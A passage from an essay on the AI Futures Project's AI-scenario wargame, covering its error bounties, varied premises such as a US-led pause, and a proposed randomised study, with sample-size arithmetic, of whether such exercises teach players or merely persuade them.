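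The AI Futures Project invites people to argue with its scenario, and offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. The bounties should improve the scenario, but players have no time to challenge it in the middle of a turn. The project also explains that it began its exercise in April 2027 because it considered this the last point at which its story was anywhere close to a robust prediction, since governments might consider extreme moves afterwards. The Montréal session began from a point nine months later, with a somewhat different AI, so people who played the earlier version may still have the old date in mind.

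Changing the premises is a better answer. In some versions of the project's exercise, the US government takes the danger seriously and leads an international agreement to pause AI. In another, China's government is the competent and worried one, and it considers both extinction and American dominance unacceptable. Someone who plays two versions can see which events depended on the setup. Few participants have time to play twice, but a facilitator could spend the last half-hour asking what would have happened if AI progress had stalled in the second turn or the first theft had failed.

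Organisers could fairly easily test whether an exercise teaches players or merely persuades them. They could randomly assign each table to a version in which AI advances quickly or one in which it stalls for three years. Before the session and a month after it, every player would estimate how fast AI will progress in reality and write a plan for an unfamiliar crisis. Outsiders would mark the plans. If players' estimates moved towards the version they played, the exercise would have persuaded them of its premise. To find out whether the game had improved their plans, organisers would also need players at some other tables to spend the same four hours reading and discussing the material instead.

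Such a study would need more people than one that teaches fellows separately, because players at the same table experience the same events. Testing a fellowship would take 63 people per group. With 12 players to a table and a correlation of 0.1 between players at the same table, that number must be multiplied by 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1, which gives about 132 people, or 11 tables, per group. Comparing the two versions would take 22 sessions, fewer than the AI Futures Project has already run, and the discussion tables would add another 11.
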